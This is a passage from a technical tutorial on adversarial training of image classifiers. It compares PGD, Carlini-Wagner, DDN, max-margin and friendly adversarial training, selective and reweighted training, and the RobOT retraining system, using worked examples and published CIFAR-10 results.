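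At κ = 0, an image that needs a change of 0.01 to be misclassified gets the same loss as one that needs a change of 2, so training gives both equal weight even though the second is already robust. PGD avoids this problem because an image that no permitted change can fool keeps a lower loss. Anyone who trains on Carlini-Wagner examples therefore has to drop the distant ones or bring them back within a perturbation budget.

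One way to fit a Carlini-Wagner change to a budget is to multiply the whole change by a single factor so that its size equals the budget. In the two-pixel classifier, rescaling the change to an L-infinity budget of 0.1 gives the image (0.500, 0.467), with a loss of 0.710. PGD reaches 0.744 within the same budget, because an L2 attack doesn't move every pixel to its limit. Rescaling to an L2 budget of 0.1 shrinks the change instead. The model then classifies the image correctly, but the loss is 0.674, still well above the original 0.513. For a linear model, this rescaled image also has the highest loss within the L2 budget. On a deep network, the direction of the nearest error may not be the direction in which the loss increases most.

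Measurements on real networks confirm that the two kinds of example lie in different places. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020) measured the length of the pixel gradient for the model's predicted label. This gradient is large near a boundary, where the model is undecided, and small far from one. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, examples from L2 attacks had much larger gradients than clean images. The gradients for examples from L-infinity attacks overlapped in size with those for clean images, which suggests that these examples usually lie well inside the wrong class.

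### The cost, and what a shorter search loses

Carlini and Wagner used up to 200,000 gradients per image when they compared objectives, while the original CIFAR-10 recipe for PGD training uses seven. To measure how many gradients the Carlini-Wagner attack needs, Rony and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a small convolutional network and one graphics card.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Success | Mean L2 | Median L2 | Time for 1,000 images |
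|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 values of c, up to 10,000 steps each | 36,009 | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 1,793 s |
| Carlini-Wagner, 4 values of c, up to 25 steps each | 60 | 100% | 0.192 | 0.154 | 3.0 s |
| Carlini-Wagner, one fixed c, up to 100 steps | 91 | 99.8% | 0.173 | 0.162 | 4.6 s |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 4.7 s |

Cutting the search to four values of c and 25 steps reduces computation by a factor of 600 and raises the mean distance by 25%. The median rises by only 6%, so most of the increase in the mean comes from a minority of images on which the short search does badly. The short versions also had favourable settings, because Rony and colleagues tuned the learning rate and c separately for them.

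Shortening the attack weakens it more on harder problems. On ImageNet, the version with four values of c found changes 3.4 times as large as those the full attack found. On MNIST, when the target was the hardest wrong class for each image, one run of 100 steps succeeded 31.7% of the time, whereas the full attack always succeeded.

An inaccurate distance does less harm in training than in a robustness test. The model still misclassifies the image, which is further past the decision boundary, much as it would be with a higher κ. The error matters more if the training method uses each image's distance to decide how far to attack it or whether to include it.

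### Fixed sets, fine-tuning and mixtures

At the speed in the table, the full attack would take about 25 hours for one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and more than 100 days for 100 epochs. The obvious way to save time is to attack the training set once, store the resulting examples and add them to the training data.

Stored examples go out of date as the model changes, and those made with κ = 0 do so fastest. If the two-pixel classifier takes one gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.1, on its Carlini-Wagner example at (0.508, 0.462), it then classifies that example correctly by a margin of 0.074, and the nearest error moves from a distance of 0.111 to 0.131. The same kind of step on the PGD example at (0.5, 0.5) leaves that example with a margin of −0.021, so it would still be an error at the next update. A higher κ keeps a stored example misclassified for longer, but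 the stored example still doesn't reflect the new errors that training creates.

Small changes to the picture can also undo these examples. In *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, Ratzlaff and Li (2018) smoothed attacked ImageNet photographs with a bilateral filter, which averages similar neighbouring pixels and preserves sharp edges. When they chose the filter's settings by hand for each image, it restored one network's original label for 99.2% of Carlini-Wagner examples. A window of three to five pixels was enough, while examples from one-step attacks needed seven. It is therefore risky to compress, resize or crop a stored example without checking afterwards that it still fools the model.

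Li and colleagues used stored examples for fine-tuning, as part of a defence with two models. A detector marks suspicious inputs and identifies which pixels look altered. Li and colleagues made many copies of each adversarial example, randomly replaced some of those pixels in each copy, and fine-tuned the classifier on the results. The fine-tuned classifier was more accurate on adversarial images but slightly less accurate on clean ones, so they used it only on inputs that the detector had marked. Against L2 attacks, it recovered the right label for up to 89% of CIFAR-10 images. That figure depends on the detector as well as the training, so it doesn't measure the robustness of the fine-tuned classifier alone.

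A batch can also mix Carlini-Wagner and PGD examples, but equal numbers do not give them equal influence. If the PGD examples lie deep in the wrong class, each has an influence of nearly 1, compared with 0.5 for a Carlini-Wagner example at the boundary, so the PGD half can supply up to two-thirds of the update. Weighting the losses corrects this. The trained model should be tested against each attack separately, since an average can hide a weakness against one of them.

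### The margin loss inside PGD

Putting Carlini and Wagner's margin loss into PGD costs almost nothing extra, but it often changes the training examples less than one might expect. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, explain why with a smoothed version of the loss:

log Σ exp(zᵢ) − z_y, summed over the wrong classes i

A smooth version of the margin loss replaces the highest wrong logit with the log-sum-exp of all the wrong logits. With ten classes, it exceeds the ordinary margin loss by at most log 9, about 2.2. Its pixel gradient points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p_y times as long, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Signed PGD steps depend only on the gradient's sign, so both losses produce the same attack unless a gradient rounds to zero.

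The smoothed and ordinary margin losses are identical when there are only two classes. With more classes, their gradients can point in different directions because the ordinary loss uses only the highest-scoring wrong class. Changing the loss therefore matters in training when several wrong classes have similarly high scores, or when the model is so confident that its cross-entropy gradients vanish.

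The parameter update should still use cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues found the gradients of the ordinary margin loss unstable, because they jump whenever the highest-scoring wrong class changes. A model that already classifies an attacked image correctly can also lower the margin loss by enlarging its logits, since doubling every logit doubles the margin without moving the decision boundary. Cross-entropy falls too, but its gradient shrinks as confidence grows.

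Ratzlaff and Li list PGD with the margin loss among their training attacks on MNIST, but they report results only for networks trained on FGSM and ordinary PGD, with the bilateral filter as the first layer. Those results still show the value of testing with a loss not used in training. The PGD-trained network scored 98.0% under PGD, 4.8 points above Mądry and colleagues' network. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack it scored 93.2%, 0.8 points below theirs.

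### Training with DDN

DDN is fast enough to run inside the training loop. For every batch, Rony and colleagues ran 100 DDN steps, took the closest misclassified image found for each original, and scaled its perturbation down to the L2 budget if it was larger. They then trained only on the resulting images. Their CIFAR-10 model had 30 epochs of this training with a budget of 1, after 200 epochs of ordinary training. Each DDN epoch takes 101 forward-backward passes per image, so the whole schedule takes about as many passes as 400 epochs of PGD-7.

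They compared the DDN-trained model with Mądry and colleagues' public network. They attacked both with the full Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and 1,000 steps of DDN, and kept the smallest change that any of the three found. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the DDN-trained model classified 67.6% of images correctly and the Mądry network 56.1%. At a budget of 1, the figures were 39.9% and 24.4%. The DDN-trained model was also more accurate on clean images, 89.0% against 87.3%.

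The comparison favours DDN, however, because the Mądry network was trained for L-infinity robustness and this was an L2 test. Croce and Hein's results from AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, allow a fairer comparison. Croce and Hein tested the DDN model alongside two networks trained with PGD for L2 robustness, one published by Engstrom and colleagues in 2019 and one by Rice and colleagues in 2020. The table also includes Ding and colleagues' model, and the budget is 0.5 throughout.

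| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Engstrom and colleagues | 90.8% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| PGD, Rice and colleagues | 88.7% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| DDN, Rony and colleagues | 89.1% | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| MMA, Ding and colleagues | 88.0% | 66.2% | 66.1% |

The 11-point advantage disappears, and both PGD models score slightly higher. The networks differ in design, so a gap of one to three points is weak evidence about the training method. But the table shows no benefit from running 100 DDN steps, since PGD does as well with about ten. It also supports the original DDN test, which overstated robustness by only about a point.

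### Max-margin training

Ding and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for training on the nearest error. Their method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary directly. (They call this distance the margin, which is not the logit margin m.)

The nearest error moves whenever the parameters change, which complicates training. Ding and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the loss at the current nearest error, with a suitable step size, increases the distance to the nearest error. No error lies closer than the current one, so once the model gets it right, the nearest remaining error must be further away. The proof assumes there is only one nearest error. If two tie, fixing one may bring the other closer, which is the same problem that invalidated the corollary to Danskin's theorem.

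They also show how training at a fixed budget can make a model easier to fool. Suppose the budget is 0.10 and the model's first error along some line lies at a distance of 0.05. An update can lower the loss on the worst permitted image, at 0.10, while moving the first error in to 0.04, so a smaller change now fools the model. When the budget is no larger than the distance to the first error, this can't happen in the same way, because lowering the highest loss raises a lower bound on that distance.

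The algorithm stores a separate attack size for every training image and handles each batch as follows.

1. Sorting: separate the images that the model misclassifies from those it gets right.
2. Attack: run PGD on each correctly classified image, using its stored size as the budget, then search by bisection along the direction PGD found until the image reaches the boundary.
3. Record: store the new distance. Leave out the attacked image if the distance exceeds a cap, d_max.
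4. Update: train on misclassified images as they are. For the others, give the clean image a weight of one third and the boundary image two thirds.

Ding and colleagues added the clean images in line 4 after an earlier version did not work well. Training on boundary images alone had made the loss surface around each image so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

Of 500 CIFAR-10 training images tracked under L2 attacks, 37.8% lay within 0.05 of the boundary in the PGD-trained model at the end of training, compared with 20.4% in the MMA model. PGD training had focused on images that were already robust and had made little progress on the hard ones. But the PGD model was trained at a budget of 2.5, five times the usual L2 setting, and the theory predicts that PGD training will have difficulty at such a large budget.

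For their L-infinity results, they attacked each image 320 times, using both PGD with ten random starts and examples transferred from every other model in the comparison. The table shows accuracy at three test budgets.

| Training method | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| PGD at 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
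| PGD rising to 24/255 over 50 epochs | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA, cap of 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

Models trained with PGD at a constant 24/255 did no better than guessing, and raising the budget gradually prevented this. MMA's clearest practical advantage is that it tolerates a badly chosen setting. Even with a cap of 32/255, models trained with it stayed accurate on clean images, because MMA perturbs each image only as much as the model can currently handle.

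AutoAttack later lowered the MMA model's measured accuracy at 8/255 from 47.2% to 41.4%. The PGD-trained Mądry network scored 44.0% under the same test and was also more accurate on clean images. TRADES scored 53.1% at almost the same budget. MMA's small lead over PGD training at 8/255 therefore depended on the attacks used in the original test.

Croce and Hein's separate results show which errors those attacks had missed. PGD with an adaptive step left the MMA model with 50.1% accuracy using cross-entropy, and 50.3% using their loss based on ratios of logit differences. When they used the second loss to target nine wrong classes in turn, accuracy fell to 41.7%. The same change lowered the Mądry network's accuracy by only 1.8 points. Ding and colleagues had checked 100 images with a gradient-free attack, which found nothing that PGD had missed. Nobody has shown that training near the boundary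 caused the gap, but the flat loss surfaces that Ding and colleagues observed may plausibly explain why untargeted attacks stalled.

### Friendly adversarial training

MMA changes how far the attack goes for each image. A simpler method keeps the ordinary budget and stops PGD soon after it succeeds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), who are not the group that introduced TRADES, call this friendly adversarial training in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. They want the image with the lowest loss among the permitted images that the model misclassifies by a margin of at least ρ. With cross-entropy, ρ is a difference between two logits, so it serves the same purpose as κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The lowest-loss image may not be the misclassified image closest to the original.

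In practice, they approximate this by checking the predicted label during PGD and stopping τ steps after the first error. If PGD never fools the model, it runs all K steps. On the two-pixel image, with no random start and steps of 0.03, PGD first succeeds after three steps. With τ = 0, training uses that image, which has a loss of 0.718. With τ = 1, it uses the one with the highest loss, 0.744. Setting τ = K gives ordinary PGD training.

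Zhang and colleagues argue that the highest-loss images can make training too difficult, especially early on. PGD may move a cat image so far past the decision boundary that it sits among the dog images, and the model then has to separate images that it represents in nearly the same way. They projected the seventh-layer outputs of a small network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, onto a plane. The two classes overlapped heavily after 20 full PGD steps, but not when PGD stopped early. Early stopping also makes training harder automatically as the model improves, because a more robust model takes more steps to fool. Early in training, fewer steps are needed, which saves computation.

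Their theoretical argument is a bound on the share of images that some permitted change can fool. The bound adds the clean loss to the loss on a friendly example or, if no permitted change causes an error, the loss on the highest-loss image. It is tighter than a bound that always uses the highest loss, because a misclassified image counts as one error whether the model is barely wrong or confidently wrong. But it assumes that the search finds an error whenever one exists. An attack that misses errors will make the bound look lower than it is, and stopping early does not help with that.

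Zhang and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than conventional adversarial training and competitive robust accuracy, and say that a model can be robust without losing any clean accuracy. "Competitive" is a weaker claim than "equal", and the MMA results show how much such a comparison can change under targeted attacks. A model trained with friendly adversarial training needs to be tested against targeted attacks too before we can conclude that it keeps its robustness.

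### Choosing the training example

PGD examples are the better default when the perturbation budget is known. PGD searches for errors within that budget, which is also where the test measures accuracy, and each example takes only a few gradient computations. Models trained on PGD examples have done at least as well under AutoAttack as models trained on nearest-error examples. The case for PGD is clearest for L-infinity budgets, because L2 attacks such as Carlini-Wagner and DDN minimize a different distance from the one the budget limits.

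Nearest-error examples make more sense when the size of the attacks is unknown, or when images differ greatly in how much they can change before the model misclassifies them. MMA suits these cases because it sets the attack size for each image and still works when the cap is poorly chosen. For L2 distance, DDN is the attack to use in the training loop. With a single large budget, it is simpler to try raising the budget gradually first.

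Early-stopped PGD is worth trying when full-strength training fails to get started or lowers clean accuracy too far. It takes a few lines of code, and raising τ makes it more like ordinary PGD. The margin loss is worth using in PGD when many cross-entropy gradients are zero or several wrong classes compete. The full Carlini-Wagner attack is best kept for measuring distances on a finished model, where computing 36,000 gradients per image is feasible for 1,000 test images.

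## Choosing which images to attack and turning them into training data

PGD training attacks every image in every batch, including images for which no permitted change can fool the model. Selective adversarial training attacks only part of each batch and leaves the rest unaltered, which removes most of the attack steps. Another procedure starts with a trained model, turns the images that the model handles badly into adversarial examples, and retrains on the stored results. Both procedures need a rule for picking images, and the evidence that an elaborate rule beats a random choice is weaker than several papers claim.

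### Attacking part of each batch

1. Batch: draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Score: run the current model on the batch and give each image a score.
3. Selection: take the images with the highest scores, or draw images at random with probabilities that depend on the scores.
4. Attack: run K steps of PGD on the selected images only.
5. Update: compute the loss on the attacked images and on the clean remainder, update the model once, and discard the attacked images.

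If a share r of the images gets K attack steps, training takes about rK + 1 forward-backward passes per image. Attacking 20% of a batch with 10 steps therefore takes 3 passes per image, compared with 11 for attacking the whole batch. If a forward pass counts as one unit, an attack step as two and an update as three, full PGD-10 takes 23 units per image and the selective version takes 7. Scoring the images with one extra forward pass raises the 7 to 8, and a score that compares two versions of each image raises it to 9. The saving depends on choosing images before the attack, because a method that attacks everything and then selects still runs all ten steps on every image.

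Two methods that attack the same images can train quite differently if they weight those images differently in the update. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, add up the losses on attacked and clean images and divide by the batch size. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, add the average loss over the attacked images to the average clean loss over the whole batch. Both formulas multiply the clean part by an adjustable factor. When that factor is 1 and 20 of 100 images are attacked, the attacked images supply 20% of the total weight in Asante's formula and half of it in Ye's.

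### Scores for ranking images

A selection score is a cheap estimate of how useful it would be to attack an image. These are the main ones:

- Loss: the cross-entropy, which is highest where the model is confidently wrong.
- Entropy: −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, summed over the classes. It is highest where the model spreads its probability evenly, and it ignores the label.
- Logit margin: z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}. Values near zero mean that two classes almost tie.
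- Gradient alignment: the cosine of the angle between the image's parameter gradient and the average gradient of the batch. A value near 1 means that the image pushes the model the same way as the batch does.
- Change under augmentation: ‖z(x) − z(T(x))‖₂ / (‖x − T(x)‖₂ + η). Here z(x) is the list of logits, T is a crop, flip or similar change that keeps the label, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

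The two-pixel classifier, with m = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.6, can rank a batch of three images that all belong to the same class. For the image (0.6, 0.4), the class probabilities are 0.599 and 0.401, so the entropy is −0.599 log 0.599 − 0.401 log 0.401, or about 0.67. The maximum for two classes is log 2, about 0.69.

| Image | Margin m | Loss | Entropy | 1/\|m\| | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
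| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 2.50 | 0.992 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.925 |
| (0.3, 0.6) | −0.9 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.986 |

Loss ranks the misclassified image (0.3, 0.6) first. Entropy and 1/|m| rank (0.6, 0.4) first because it lies closest to the boundary. Gradient alignment also ranks it first, but for a reason unrelated to the boundary. For images of one class, the direction of this classifier's parameter gradient depends only on the pixel values, and those of (0.6, 0.4) are midway between those of the other two images. All four scores rank (0.9, 0.2) last. PGD at ε = 0.1 can lower that image's margin only to 1.2, so skipping it seems safe.

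Ye and colleagues use 1/|m| as a sampling weight, which would pick (0.6, 0.4) about 60% of the time when drawing one image. The weight ignores the sign of m, so an image the model gets badly wrong is as unlikely to be picked as one it gets confidently right. For the first two epochs, they select images at random because an untrained model's margins mean little.

Asante and colleagues object that a score computed at one point can't be used to tell how steeply the logits change nearby. They prove this with a classifier whose margin at an image is A and falls by n per unit of distance. With A = 100 and n = 10,000, the model looks certain, yet the boundary is only 0.01 away. The objection is correct, and it is why they prefer to measure the change under augmentation.

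Their own score has a weakness too, which shows up in the two-pixel classifier. If the other class's logit is fixed at zero, the logits change exactly as m does. Flipping (0.6, 0.4) swaps its pixels and changes m by 1.0 over a distance of 0.283, for a score of about 3.5. Brightening both pixels by 0.1 changes m by 0.1 over a distance of 0.141, for a score of 0.7. Every other image gets the same two scores, because a linear classifier is equally steep everywhere, so any ranking would come entirely from which augmentation each image happened to draw. Steepness does vary in a deep network, but Asante and colleagues draw only one augmentation per image, so some of this noise must remain. They also prove that the score never exceeds the steepest slope in a neighbourhood of the image. The proof assumes that the augmented image lies inside that neighbourhood, but a flip or crop usually changes pixels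 by far more than 8/255.

### How much robustness selection keeps

The best-tested results come from Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples*. Their method, subset adversarial training, splits the training set once, before adversarial training, and attacks only the images in the chosen part, so the model never trains on attacked versions of the others. To rank the images, they first trained an ordinary model and averaged each image's entropy over that model's training epochs. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5, with the highest-entropy images chosen first and seven PGD steps per attack in training. The last column is rK + 1 and leaves out the compute used for the ranking.

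| Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9% | 52.1% | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 91.2% | 59.1% | 2.4 |
| 25,000 | 89.4% | 66.3% | 4.5 |
| 50,000 (all) | 89.2% | 69.0% | 8 |

Attacking half the images reduces the number of passes by 44% and lowers robust accuracy by 2.7 points. Attacking a fifth reduces passes by 70% but lowers robust accuracy by 9.9 points, which is worthwhile only when computation is very limited. Training with TRADES instead recovers three of those points but lowers clean accuracy by 3.8 points.

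Attacking only some of the training images works because the model also becomes more robust on images that were not attacked. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cat images during training, the model withstood AutoAttack on 37.8% of test images from the other nine classes, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When they attacked only the car images, the figure was 17.1%.

Choosing images at random did about as well as attacking the highest-entropy images first on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class part of ImageNet, and it doesn't require training an ordinary model first. Only attacking the easiest images first did clearly worse. Replacing entropy with either of two other difficulty measures changed little. With 5,000 attacked images on CIFAR-100, the three measures gave robust accuracies between 21.0% and 22.3%. Losch and colleagues suspect that variety among the attacked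 images matters more than closeness to the decision boundary.

Attacking only the hardest images can make adversarial training fail. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, models trained on attacks against only the hardest 10% of images ended with 0% robust accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. This did not happen with a random 10% or the easiest 10%. Using ten attack steps of 1/255 reduced the problem but did not remove it.

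*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) offers similar evidence. It measures an image's difficulty by how often a model misclassified it during training. In one experiment, CIFAR-10 models trained on 10,000 hard and 10,000 random images until the learning rate dropped, then continued on all of them, only the random ones, or only the hard ones. Dropping the hard images improved robustness. An image that the model keeps getting wrong may be ambiguous or mislabeled. A correctly classified image near the decision boundary is a more plausible candidate for attack, but a loss score doesn't separate the two kinds.

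### Claims of matching full PGD training

Two studies nevertheless report that a good score lets a model match or beat full PGD training. Ye and colleagues attacked 25% of each batch and tested with 40 PGD steps. Asante and colleagues attacked 20% or 30% and tested with 50. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, using Asante's 20% setting.

| Images attacked | Ye: clean | Ye: PGD-40 | Asante: clean | Asante: PGD-50 |
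|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% | 73.87% | 36.09% |
| Random choice | 71.28% | 30.23% | 71.44% | 31.95% |
| Small margin | 79.32% | 40.25% | 73.56% | 31.92% |
| Aligned gradient | 73.48% | 32.19% | – | – |
| Large change under augmentation | – | – | 74.40% | 38.49% |

Margin selection beat random selection by ten points in Ye's experiment, but the two were level when Asante and colleagues reran it. Ye's result is therefore a weak basis for choosing a score, and nobody has yet repeated the augmentation result. Asante's method came within half a point of full PGD training on MNIST, and was about four points ahead on CIFAR-100 and a 200-class set of small ImageNet pictures.

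The full-PGD baselines also look too low. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps at the same budget. Asante's training may have been too short, since the ordinary network reached a clean accuracy of only 83.5%, against 95.2% for Mądry's, and Asante and colleagues examine scores at epochs 8, 12 and 16. In a short run, a batch that is 80% clean may help the model learn the classes sooner, and full PGD training could catch up later. Ye's ordinary network kept 11.55% accuracy under attack, while Asante's kept none, which suggests that Ye's test was weaker. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack in their set-up but report no figures for it, and Asante and colleagues don't use it. PGD with cross-entropy has overstated other models' robustness by ten points or more, so neither study establishes that selection improves robustness.

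The measured time savings are smaller than the number of passes would suggest. Ye's training time on CIFAR-10 fell from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, a 22% cut that the paper calls nearly twofold. Asante's fell from 18.73 to 16.13 minutes on CIFAR-10, or 14%, but from 36.63 to 15.95 minutes on CIFAR-100. The larger saving is hard to trust because the two datasets have the same number of images at the same size, and every selective method took about as long on one as on the other. Only the ordinary and full-PGD runs took twice as long on CIFAR-100. Margin selection took 99.94 minutes in the CIFAR-10 rerun, five times as long as attacking every image. Computing a margin takes one forward pass, so the slowdown is more likely to come from the code than from the score.

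Selecting after the attack saves even less time. *Adversarial training with informed data selection* (Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues, 2023) runs 20 PGD steps on every image, pools the clean and attacked versions, and updates the model on the half with the highest loss. Total training time on CIFAR-10 fell from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds, about 2%. The attack takes about 40 of the 43 units of computation per image, so even skipping the update would save only 7%. The method may still be useful for balancing clean and attacked images. Mendonça and colleagues report slightly better clean accuracy and nearly the same robust accuracy, but they consider only PGD. In Asante's rerun at a 20% selection ratio, clean accuracy fell to 44.66%.

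Images can also be selected with a trial attack that takes little compute. In *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, Gupta and Narayan (2023) add random noise of up to 60 brightness levels to each image, and separately draw a few grid lines on it. They keep the 30% to 40% of images whose predicted label changes, and attack these in every third update. CIFAR-10 training time fell from 49.7 to 25.1 hours, while the reported robust accuracy fell only from 86.10% to 85.46%. But they trained on FGSM examples and report no PGD test. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network failed on every PGD example, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness.

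A good way to start saving computation is to attack a random half of each batch. Using a score to choose the images is worthwhile only if it produces a more robust model than random selection of the same share, as tested with a stronger attack than plain PGD.

### Weighting images instead of dropping them

Selection gives each image's attacked version a weight of one or zero. Weighting allows values in between. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, attacks every image as usual and counts the number of PGD steps, s, that the model withstands before its first error. The weight falls as s rises:

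weight = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2s/K))]

K is the total number of steps, and λ shifts the curve. A very large λ makes all the weights equal, which gives standard PGD training. GAIRAT then rescales the weights in each batch to sum to one. It uses equal weights at first, while the step counts are still unreliable.

With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that the model already misclassifies has s = 0 and a weight of almost exactly 1. The model misclassifies the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4) after three steps of 0.03, so that image gets a weight of 0.98. The model still classifies (0.9, 0.2) correctly after all ten steps, so its weight is 0.00005. After rescaling, the first two images contribute about equally to the update and (0.9, 0.2) contributes almost nothing. GAIRAT doesn't reduce the number of attack steps, because it needs the full attack to find the weights.

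GAIRAT gives more weight to the images that are easiest to attack. The argument is that a network has limited capacity, and the attacked versions of these images do most to shape the decision boundary. Even large networks that fit clean images perfectly still make errors on attacked training images after 100 epochs. The GAIRAT paper reports better robustness than standard adversarial training, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. It also acknowledges that misclassified images far from the boundary may be outliers that are better discarded, but the method gives them large weights.

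*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) re-examined the method and found that its gains shrank under attacks that work on the logits. The original attack had missed existing errors, as happened with defensive distillation. A weight of 0.00005 may contribute to the problem because training then does almost nothing to keep a safe-looking image safe. The step count also comes from the same kind of attack that later overstates the robustness. Selective training with a hard cut-off runs the same risk.

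### Selecting, refining and retraining

The select-refine-retrain procedure repairs weak points in a model that is already in use, without training it again from scratch.

1. Seeds: score the training images with the finished model and choose seed examples. Include every class and a range of scores.
2. Refinement: attack each seed. Use PGD if the budget is fixed, or Carlini-Wagner with κ above zero if the aim is to correct the nearest errors.
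3. Error check: round the pixels to whole values and confirm that the model still gets each image wrong.
4. Label check: look at a sample of the results, starting with the highest-loss seeds and the largest changes. Remove any image that no longer shows its labelled class.
5. Duplicates: limit the number of examples per seed, and drop those that are nearly identical.
6. Retraining: add the remaining examples to the original training data, with the seeds' correct labels, and retrain.
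7. Fresh attack: attack the new model. If it is still too easy to fool, return to line 1 and use the new model.

The label check matters most for Carlini-Wagner examples, because that attack has no distance limit and can change an image until a person would also label it differently. It matters for high-loss seeds too, since a photograph's loss may be high because its label is wrong, and training on attacked versions of it reinforces the wrong label. Duplicates arise when restarts from one seed end at almost the same perturbation. All versions of a seed should go in the same set, either training or validation, or the validation score will be too high.

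Stored examples go out of date partly because retraining can create new weaknesses. Suppose training changes the two-pixel classifier to m = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1.85. The original image (0.6, 0.4) now has a margin of 0.35, and the stored PGD example at (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 0.15, so the model classifies both correctly. But the second weight has changed sign, so darkening the second pixel now lowers the margin. A new attack within the same budget reaches (0.5, 0.3), where the margin is −0.05 and the model is wrong. Further training on the stored example would do little to correct this error.

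You can check whether the stored examples need replacing by attacking the same seeds again. If the current model gets most of the stored examples right but still fails on the fresh ones, the stored set needs replacing. One set may be enough for a few epochs of fine-tuning, but longer training needs new examples every few epochs, so Gupta and Narayan repeat their selection every four epochs.

Regenerating examples with PGD takes little compute. Ten steps on 5,000 seeds take 50,000 passes, the same number as one ordinary epoch on CIFAR-10. The full Carlini-Wagner attack needs about 36,000 gradients per image, or the equivalent of about 3,600 ordinary epochs for the same seeds, so anyone who uses it has to choose far fewer seeds or run a shorter search.

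### RobOT, a test-and-retrain system

*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies the software-testing practice of finding and fixing bugs to image classifiers. It generates adversarial examples, adds a selection of them to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats until accuracy on a separate adversarial validation set reaches a target the user chose.

RobOT selects finished adversarial examples instead of clean seeds, so its score has to compare attacks on different images. Loss alone is a poor measure, because a high loss is easy to reach on some images and impossible on others. RobOT estimates instead how much further the loss could still rise within the budget. For an L-infinity budget, an altered image x′ and a pixel gradient g at x′, the score is

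ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

For the two-pixel image with ε = 0.1, the score is 0.20 before the attack and 0 at (0.5, 0.5), where PGD can go no further. The score is also zero if the gradient has vanished, even when the model is right and confident, so a score of zero does not always mean a high loss.

RobOT gives the version for L2 budgets as ε‖g‖₂, which mistakenly omits the second term. The proof assumes that no permitted image is further than ε from x′, but two permitted images can be up to 2ε apart. At the highest-loss point for the two-pixel image within an L2 budget of 0.1, the correct score is 0, but the printed formula gives 0.18. The printed formula depends only on how steep the loss is, so it can rank a finished attack as unfinished.

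RobOT has two selection rules. One divides the range of scores into equal sections and draws the same number of examples from each. The other takes half from the top of the ranking and half from the bottom. Wang and colleagues compared both with DeepGini, which selects images whose class probabilities are most even, much as an entropy score does. They made the examples with FGSM and ten-step PGD, added 1% to 10% of them to the training data, and retrained for 10 epochs, or 40 on CIFAR-10. Both rules beat DeepGini in almost every case. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the selected examples' higher and more varied losses, which fits Losch's suspicion that variety matters.

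RobOT can also generate its own examples. It multiplies each step by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 so that runs from one seed do not repeat the same perturbation. In 20 minutes on CIFAR-10, it produced 4,050 examples. ADAPT, a generator that tries to activate as many of the network's units as possible, produced 6,947 in the same time. Retraining on RobOT's examples still gave a larger reported gain in robustness, 27.36% compared with 20.54% for ADAPT's.

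These gains are hard to convert into the usual robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured them on a prepared set of 10,000 FGSM and 10,000 PGD examples per dataset, made with the same settings as the training examples. A retrained model can do well on such a set and still fail against a fresh attack. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM step was 0.01, less than a third of the usual budget of 8/255, and clean accuracy fell only from 90.39% to 90.13%, a much smaller drop than PGD training usually causes. With the better selection rule, the retrained CIFAR-10 models were between 18% and 25% accurate on examples from three other generators, including ADAPT. Wang and colleagues did not try Carlini-Wagner examples.

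## Recognising and correcting failed training

Adversarial training can fail while the training loss keeps falling. It therefore helps to log accuracy after every epoch on clean images, under one FGSM step, and under PGD-10, using both a fixed batch of training images and about 1,000 held-out images. PGD-10 on 1,000 images takes 10,000 forward-backward passes, about 2.5% of a PGD-7 training epoch on CIFAR-10.

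### Label leaking

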